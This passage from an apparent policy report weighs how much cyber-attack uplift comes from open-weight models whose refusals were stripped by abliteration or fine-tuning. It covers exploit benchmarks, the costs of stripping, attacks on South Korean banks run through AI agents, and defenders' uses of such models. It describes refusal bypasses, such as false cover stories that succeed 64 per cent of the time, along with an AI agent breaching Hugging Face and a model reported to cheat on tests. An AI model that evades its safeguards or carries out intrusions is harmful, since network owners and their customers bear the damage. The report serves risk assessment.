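Because the score is the product of the two measures, it is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous requests than on harmless exam questions, as the researchers acknowledge. An attacker may also need a long, original answer, which exam questions with short, known answers don't test. The score is most useful for comparing versions of one model, or models of different sizes, and a value of 0.5 does not mean that half of all attacks would succeed.

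### Damage and leftover refusals

Removing guardrails can make a model worse at other tasks, and in one test fine-tuning did more damage than abliteration. Dombrowski and colleagues asked each Llama model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the answers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the smallest model's rating from 0.80 to 0.58 and the 8-billion-weight model's from 0.93 to 0.70. The largest model's rating fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. After abliteration, no Llama model's rating changed by more than 0.02.

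The multiple-choice exam missed nearly all of this damage, since a model can pick the right letter and still write poor answers. Claims that a model has kept its abilities without its guardrails therefore warrant caution. The edited GLM-5.3, for example, scored no lower on science questions, which is somewhat reassuring to an attacker but does not show that the model can still carry out a long programming task as well as before.

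Abliteration does not always work. The toolkit's method found no usable refusal direction in the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers could not make a good abliterated version of the 405-billion-weight Llama, so the table has no result for it. Hadley describes removing guardrails from the largest models as uncertain and often damaging, though he also cites a demonstration on Kimi K2.

Removing refusals can also have less visible side effects on tasks the model never refused. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared original and abliterated models from two families on a decision task. The originals never refused in 10,800 decisions, so the changes could not have come from lifting a refusal. In both families, the abliterated models differed from the originals in how optimistic they were and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their expressed confidence rose in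 one family and fell in the other, although the same method was used on both. Fewer expressions of doubt could make an abliterated model's mistakes harder for a novice to notice.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors to test whether refusals are becoming harder to remove, and found no consistent trend. When the researchers removed a refusal direction, the newer Olmo model kept much more of its refusal behavior than the older one. The newer Qwen and Gemma models kept somewhat more, and the newer Mistral Small kept no more than its predecessor. With a second removal method, the newer Qwen still kept more than its predecessor, but the newer Gemma kept less.

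How much the model pairs differ beyond chance depends on the scale. About 80 per cent of the variation between pairs exceeded what chance would produce when measured in percentage points, but only 20 per cent did in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, a fall in the refusal rate from 4 to 2 per cent is about as large as one from 50 to 33 per cent, because both roughly halve the odds of a refusal. Percentage points matter more to someone using the model, who cares how often it refuses. The results give little support to the idea that time alone is solving the problem, and someone who finds one model's guardrails hard to remove can try a different method or model.

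### From an answer to an attack

A model can comply with a request and still give a wrong answer. The pilot by Tech Against Terrorism graded the content of answers as well as models' willingness to give them. For each request, the testers ran equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person would find in a comparable time, then compared the model's answer with the results. Of the 27 models, 15 produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. Most of these models had not had their guardrails removed, so the result is better evidence about weak guardrails than about removal, but it shows that at least some of the answers that guardrails should block are correct.

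Test prompts also differ from attacks in length. Most refusal tests consist of one question and one graded answer, while breaking into a network takes many steps, and a mistake in one can make later steps fail. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a fully compliant model gets each one right with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. It completes the attack with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. At 0.9 per step, the figure is about 35 per cent. Real attackers can retry and correct errors, so these numbers are illustrative, but they show why a modest gain in ability can matter more than eliminating the last few percentage points of refusals.

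Refusals that remain after fine-tuning are a smaller obstacle than remaining errors, because a user sees a refusal at once and can ask again or reword the request. A beginner may not recognise faulty attack code until it fails. Errors offer less protection with GLM-5.3, because Anthropic's researchers also found that it can build complete, working exploits on its own.

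## How much cyber uplift a stripped model gives

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to abilities the model already had. Further training on attack tasks can add new abilities, but it takes far more work. The strongest open-weight models gained their cyber abilities from their developers' training, so the uplift from a stripped model depends mainly on how capable it was when it was released.

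### Released ability and added ability

Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 shows the effect of removing guardrails alone. *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that the model's general and cyber abilities barely declined. It does not suggest that the edit made the model better at hacking.

An attacker with money and skill might also train the model to be more capable. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how dangerous such an attacker could make gpt-oss, which OpenAI was preparing to release. They trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For cybersecurity, they let the model write and run code while it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the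 solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web.

The maliciously trained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level on the company's scale of dangerous capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have been slightly more capable in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

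The comparison with o3 supports the release only if OpenAI's training came close to the best an attacker could manage, then or later. Attackers can keep improving their methods after a release, so a worst case estimated in August 2025 could turn out too low. The comparison with other open models is an argument about marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out a weakness in such arguments, which is that many small increases in risk can add up.

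The study's scores are now out of date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) put that open model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. The study's method is still useful because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so its report does not cover what a determined attacker could add by further training.

GLM-5.3 is an example of how much a developer can improve a model through further training. Z.ai built it on the same base as GLM-5.2, which has roughly 700 billion weights, and attributes all of its gains to more reinforcement learning and new artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

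Japan's AI Safety Institute compared the two models on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns up to 16 points, with partial credit for stages such as crashing the engine and full marks for making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37 points and GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage, control over what the program does next, on eight of the flaws, while GLM-5.2 did not reach it on any.

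Z.ai developed the model's hacking skills partly on purpose, although the title of its announcement, "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", could suggest they were an accident. The company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Antipov adds that, by Z.ai's account, these skills grew faster than it expected as training went on. The model also improved at ordinary programming. On FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, it ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA. A developer that trains a model to program better may therefore find it hard to avoid making it better at hacking too.

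Removing refusals changes whether a model starts to help, while training that adds ability has to make the model get long chains of steps right. That requires many tasks that a computer can score automatically and many attempts at each. The Japanese institute's run of GLM-5.3 through the 41 ExploitBench tasks took over 74 hours and would have cost $679 at list prices, or about $16.60 per task. At that rate, a training run with 100,000 similar attempts would cost nearly $1.7 million, not counting engineers' pay for building the tasks. The number of attempts is invented, and a developer pays less than list price for its own model, but removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic only about $4,400. An attacker who downloads the weights avoids the larger cost because the developer has already paid it.

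### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators often express an open-weight model's ability as a lag, the number of months earlier that a closed model of similar ability came out. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

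The two ends of the newer estimate come from different kinds of test. The shorter lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight call for an expert with ten or more years of experience, and the rest fall in between. Given five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. But with only eight expert tasks, the test can miss differences between models at the expert level.

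The seven-month figure comes from a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. This one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It is unclear from the results whether it lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. The institute treats the lag on ranges as weaker evidence than the lag on narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges.

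CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2 with a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it solves the same task about 9 per cent of the time. This method lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests, but it reduces each model's cyber ability to a single number, so a model that is good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them can get the same number as one with the opposite strengths.

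In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

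Completing the whole attack matters most to an attacker, and the average of 17 steps doesn't show how often that happened. Kimi K3 did it in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did it in six and seven out of ten. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has about a 65 per cent chance of completing at least one. The one in ten estimate is very rough because it comes from only ten attempts. Failed attempts had no consequences in the simulation, but on a real network they may alert the owner.

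Lower costs make repeated attempts more practical. According to UK AISI, a full-length run of GLM-5.2 on the range would cost about $46 at its developer's prices, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open-weight model, would cost $1.19.

The same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how fast closed models are improving. A model four months behind is nearly as good if they are improving slowly, but can be much worse if they are improving quickly. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its estimate for GLM-5.2 did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps. GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview on exploits four months later.

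### What GLM-5.3 can do

Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview 410 attempts each on ExploitBench and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 built 50 (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview built 56 (13.7 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Several earlier models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, scored near zero, according to Antipov. Anthropic also set 100 tasks based on flaws in open-source projects, in which the model had to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

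CAISI's assessment of 17 September is less favourable to GLM-5.3. Vonk recounts that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but placed it about four months behind the best US models. On ExploitBench, it scored 61.1 per cent, against 100 per cent for the best US model. The gap was proportionally wider on ExploitGym, another exploit benchmark, at 9.4 against 44.4 per cent.

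Much of the disagreement comes from different scoring rules and different rivals. The table shows four evaluators' results for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, as percentages.

| Evaluator | Scoring | GLM-5.3 | Closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only, every attempt counts | 12.2 | 13.7 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Partial credit, one attempt per flaw | 52.1 | 32.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
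| Z.ai | Partial credit | 54.4 | 78.0 (Claude Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1 | 100 (best US score) |

The three figures that include partial credit are fairly close. Anthropic's is much lower because it counts only complete exploits, and most attempts earn partial credit without producing one. Anthropic also used a model from April for comparison, while CAISI used the best US result available in September. So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the best closed models of the spring but was still behind those of the autumn.

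The Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 underestimated the model, which averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than its predecessor. According to the logs, it had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the evaluators corrected how their software handled the model's reasoning between turns, it submitted work on every task and averaged 8.34. The evaluators warn that failure under one set of conditions does not prove that an open model lacks an ability, since its users can change the tools and information they give it.

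ExploitBench covers only one part of an attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, examined longer operations with 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. That is a low standard, as the Kimi K3 result illustrates. GLM-5.3 moved from a compromised application to internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

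The evidence is more mixed on finding new flaws than on exploiting flaws that someone else has found. Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in code, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 was further behind at turning flaws into attacks. In a timed test, according to Baptista and Chen, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, a larger gain from the extra time.

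A high CyberGym score does not mean that the model can reliably discover unknown flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the benchmark measures something else, and notes that in the original CyberGym research, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. A beginner would struggle to tell which crashes revealed new flaws.

Models' memory of the code they are tested on also inflates some scores. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. In some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. A real undiscovered flaw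 is usually in the original too, so the comparison would not reveal it.

GLM-5.3 can still find unknown flaws. An Anthropic researcher gave it a local copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several new flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, that run would have cost $20.40. These sessions show what is possible with an expert in charge, but not how often it happens, because Vonk's account includes no failed sessions.

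### From a model's score to a person's uplift

Almost all of these figures measure a model working alone, while uplift is a difference between two results for a person:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best other means

Suppose a beginner could never build a browser exploit unaided but can use GLM-5.3 well enough to get its 12 per cent success rate. The uplift over having no AI is then 12 percentage points. If the beginner already has another model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the uplift is only two points. An expert who would have succeeded anyway gains nothing by this measure but may save days of work.

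RAND's controlled trial and the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues concern access to AI in general, so they cannot isolate the effect of a stripped open-weight model. The evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had no human comparison group. Anthropic's sessions with its researchers also lacked one, so the number of hours the researchers saved is unknown.

To isolate the effect of removing refusals, a trial would need at least three groups: one with the stripped model, one with the same model as released, and one with only the other tools attackers can get. Comparing the first two groups would measure that effect, and comparing the last two would measure what the model's release had already contributed.

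It is hard to establish what else attackers can get. CAISI and UK AISI tested the leading US models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. But ordinary customers get those models with filters and monitoring, and can use some of the strongest only after vetting. A closed model that scores 100 per cent in a laboratory may therefore help a criminal less than an open one that scores 61 per cent. For an attacker without privileged access, GLM-5.3's four-month lag may matter less than having a private copy that nobody can cut off.

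The test conditions, however, push the estimate up. "The Last Ones" has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one complete run that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. That is already a serious ability, since many organisations run such networks, but the run is little evidence of how the model would do against a bank with a security team.

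ExploitBench has a similar limit. It runs V8 on its own, while a real browser confines the engine in a sandbox that stops code from reaching the rest of the computer. An exploit that gets a full score could still fail to harm anyone using Chrome. The model's training data may also have included public analyses of the flaws. Testing on known flaws still reflects a real threat, because attackers can study a published patch and target anyone who has not installed it.

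For such flaws, a model might increase the number of attacks more than their sophistication. The Japanese institute's run produced seven exploits that could execute any code, for $679 in total, or about $97 each. The total includes failed attempts but not the work needed to get past a browser's sandbox. An expert could have built the same exploits, but experts are scarce, and a person with one working set-up can run it on many flaws at once.

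Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that tests of single skills miss most of the danger. He thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so the ability to automate many tasks privately matters more. He describes attackers supervising teams of AI agents that break into networks, keep their access and spread to other machines. If he is right, a model could give substantial uplift without being outstanding at exploits, and GLM-5.2 would already have been capable enough. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast of how criminals will organise their work, which benchmark scores cannot confirm.

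The same abilities help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The security company Aikido built a model on GLM-5.3 that looks for flaws without sending a customer's source code to an outside cloud. In Aikido's own tests, GLM-5.3 found 25 of 32 known flaws in at least one of three runs, according to Antipov. Whether uplift for attackers leads to more successful attacks therefore also depends on how quickly defenders find and fix the same flaws.

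### How much of the uplift comes from stripping

The scores above come from models with their trained refusals still in place, apart from Anthropic's check on its edited GLM-5.3. Those refusals rarely blocked a task, so the scores probably don't understate by much what a stripped version could do. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's 13 scenarios, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of UK AISI's narrow tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

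In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 messages.

Stripping a model of its guardrails adds little to its ability to do tasks it doesn't refuse. For a technically skilled attacker who can present an attack as ordinary security work, most of the uplift from GLM-5.2 therefore came when its weights were published.

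Stripping matters more when the request is recognisably criminal. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 refused every direct order to attack a remote system, but a false cover story worked 64 per cent of the time. If stripping raises that to 100 per cent and leaves ability unchanged, the attacker's chance of success rises by a factor of about 1.6. The gain is smaller if the attacker could have retried the cover story instead. By comparison, Z.ai's training raised the number of ExploitBench flaws on which the model reached the most advanced stage from zero to eight.

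Long unattended operations could be an exception. A model that refuses 1 per cent of messages would look almost fully compliant on a test of single questions. But if each message carries the same independent risk of refusal, the model would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 messages without refusing. A person can reword a refused request and continue, but an automated attack may stop until someone notices. Removing the last few refusals would then save the attacker a lot of supervision, even without making the model better at hacking.

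Exploit benchmarks also leave out tasks whose purpose is hard to disguise, such as writing an extortion demand to a hospital. These tasks need little technical ability, so a small stripped model may do them well enough, and a refusal would be the main obstacle. A beginner who states a criminal aim plainly and doesn't know how to reword it probably gains more from stripping than an expert does.

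## Who uses stripped models, and what harm has been recorded

A beginner who wants a stripped model rarely has to make one, because other people have already published them. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) said the site had over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

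The two recent counts cover different tags, so the difference between them does not measure two months of growth. The tenfold rise since 2024 is a better sign that supply has grown, but it is weak evidence of how much the models are used. One stripped model can appear several times in versions compressed for different hardware, and a tiny model counts as much as a huge one.

### What a ready-made copy saves

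Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's guardrails. If a thousand people used one published copy made at that price, the removal would cost $4.40 per user, and only the person who made the copy would need to know how to remove guardrails. The saving is much smaller for a model like Llama 3.3, whose guardrails the *Financial Times* removed in under ten minutes. Published copies therefore matter most for the largest and most capable models.

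Someone who downloads a stripped GLM-5.3 still needs data-centre hardware to run it. Abliteration AI runs modified models on its own machines and sells access, so its customers don't need that hardware. The company's page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists a modified GLM-5.3 among its models. The service launched in September 2026, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026). By comparison, renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost about $11,700 for a month of continuous use. A subscriber gets only a small share of such a machine, but that is enough for occasional questions.

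Buying access to a stripped model also makes the user a company's customer again, so the company could in principle log what the user does. Abliteration AI advertises audit tools for businesses, but also "zero retention by default". If that policy covers customers' requests, investigators might find no record of them after an attack.

Some publishers market stripped models for attacks. Stokel-Walker found one who claims that a modified GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. That figure is plausible, since Anthropic's edited version refused 2 to 12 per cent. Another version's publishers say it produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face removed one model of this kind in early October and left others up. The marketing suggests who the publishers hope will download their models, but it isn't evidence of who actually downloads them.

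### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used AI to break into South Korean financial firms and steal customers' data. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed the details of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Most of the victims were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank (40,000 people) and Shinhan Bank (25,000).

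The American security company CrowdStrike identified the attacker's servers and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is a Chinese program that directs AI agents through penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It relies on a language model for reasoning. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

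Many news reports said that the attacker had used Claude, but Claude Code can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike's quoted findings tie GLM-5.3 and Grok to some of the attacker's sessions but do not identify the model used in the others.

None of these accounts mentions a stripped model. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of API access, which suggests that the model ran on someone else's servers and was not a copy the attacker had altered. A reseller could serve a stripped model, and stripped versions of DeepSeek 4.1 and GLM-5.3 were on Hugging Face by November, but nothing published links them to the bank attacks. The attacker's files also contained instructions in Chinese telling a model how to carry out penetration testing. These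 could have helped pass off the intrusion as legitimate work to an ordinary model, though a stripped model would need instructions too. On this evidence, the bank attacks count as harm involving open-weight models, but not as harm from removing their guardrails.

It is also hard to tell how much AI increased the attacker's abilities. President Lee Jae Myung said after the breaches that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease. The attacker seems to have been inexperienced at crime, because they stole the data without a specific plan for making money from it and then asked an AI model where to sell it. But they also had a model write a security researcher's CV, which listed an age of 26 and a degree from a Chinese university. If the CV is accurate, the attacker may have had relevant training. CrowdStrike could not confirm the details, and the attacker had first given a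 date of birth in 2007, which does not fit that age.

The banks' own defences probably mattered as well. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike blames both the attacker's AI tools and weak security. Regulators told financial firms to check every system reachable from the internet for missing or inadequate login controls. An attacker can get into a system with those weaknesses without a model that can build browser exploits.

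### Other attacks with open models

ARTEX's developer stopped publishing the program after the bank attacks. The developer said it was meant for security testing and that there would be no more public versions or support, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This had little effect on people who already had copies. In late November the FBI warned that modified versions and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever had planted it, so criminals who download tools from strangers risk being hacked themselves.

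A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China was using ARTEX from 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew it. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike says the group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. Activity from a single ARTEX controller reached at least 14 countries in 11 days.

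AI seems to have helped the group attack more organisations, but the size of the increase is unknown because nobody has published an estimate of how many it would have attacked in the same period without AI. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the models as DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". Neither description suggests that the group used a stripped model.

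The remaining evidence is weaker. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attack may not have involved open weights. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used or experimented with AI tools, including models run on its own machines. This is closer to the feared case of a capable attacker whom no provider can monitor, but those models may still have had their guardrails.

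Criminals also have ways to use a model without stripping it. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. Some got instructions from the model for bypassing its own limits. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that GLM-5.2 might resist such attempts better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Both accounts could be true, since a model can be harder to manipulate than its rivals and still be easy for an experienced hacker to get past.

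### How much the lack of attributed attacks proves

AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, wrote in October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. If an open model with strong hacking skills and weak refusals were as dangerous as its critics feared, we would expect to have seen some damage by then.

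The South Korean case complicates Lambert's claim. CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 among the attacker's models, but only as a supplement to DeepSeek, and no public account describes a step that depended on it. The claim is therefore correct if "attributed" means that GLM-5.3 made the attack possible, but not if it means only that an attacker used the model.

Slow attribution, one objection critics can raise, was not a problem in the two ARTEX campaigns. CrowdStrike reported on the bank attacks within about two weeks of their start, and on Vapor Panda 12 days after the first activity it had seen from the controller. Critics can also object that a model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no provider logs. In both campaigns, investigators learned which models the attackers had used because the attackers had carelessly left files exposed on their own servers, including records of their AI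 sessions. We may therefore learn little from the known cases about attackers who run a stripped model privately and secure their files.

Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers had used GLM-5.3 in ten serious attacks, and investigators had a 10 per cent chance of identifying the model in each. The chance that they would identify it in none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence of safety. If they had a 50 per cent chance each time, the figure would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence. Nobody has measured how often investigators can actually identify the model. A month is also a short time for a criminal group to adopt a new model, carry out an attack and be discovered.

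Lambert returned to the question at the end of October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people had started to call "Black October", as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off, but sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. These are disclosures rather than attacks, and finding more flaws can help defenders if they patch in time. The wave provides little evidence about stripped models in particular.

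### Defenders who need a model that does not refuse

The best-documented benefit comes from Hugging Face, which disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its security team had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, so it used AI to read the logs. The team first tried leading models through their commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company as saying that those guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

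The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. This also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs inside the company, which matters even when a closed model would answer the requests. According to SC Media, Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run before an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the model whose guardrails hindered the team came from a leading US company, which Hugging Face did not name.

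The intruder was one of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That model was closed, while an open model helped to investigate the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saw the incident as support for giving every defender broad access to AI. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company's business is hosting open models, but the refusals were a real obstacle during an emergency.

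Nothing in the company's account suggests that it used a stripped GLM-5.2. The case is therefore strong evidence for letting defenders run open-weight models, but weaker evidence that they need copies without any refusals. Much security work may not require such copies. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, and the security company Graphistry recommended using GLM-5.2 as released. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

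Stripped models are more useful than guarded ones for defensive work that looks criminal out of context. To test whether a company's staff would fall for a fraudulent email, a security tester has to write a convincing one. A team that builds a filter for extremist or abusive text needs many examples of it. In its marketing, Abliteration AI lists security testers, content moderation teams and AI researchers among its intended customers, and refusals do get in the way of their work. Researchers also strip models to measure the safety gap, which they could not do with the released version alone. A closed model's developer could instead relax refusals for vetted testers, if it can tell testers from criminals.

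### Disagreement over publishing them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, rejects the idea that a stripped model is made for harm. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker, and he calls the training that produces refusals "censorship". He is right that removing refusals does not by itself give a model a criminal purpose. But a stripped model that can build exploits is more dangerous than one that can't, so his description fits a small model better than it fits GLM-5.3.

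George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, takes nearly the opposite view. At a conference in Barcelona in November, he said that frontier capability was now available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He later called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Kurtz has a commercial interest in the threat, since his company sells protection against cyberattacks. "Frontier" is also a slight overstatement, because CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models. But CrowdStrike has found attackers using open-weight models against banks and governments, which supports part of his claim.

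Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host such models.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, objects mainly to how widely stripped models are distributed. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. He calls the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Weidmann's defence does not answer this objection, which doesn't depend on a stripped model being malicious in itself. The objection does assume that a significant number of would-be attackers cannot or will not remove the safeguards themselves. The cost of stripping the largest models makes that likely, but no recorded attack yet confirms it.

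## Safeguards in the model and at release

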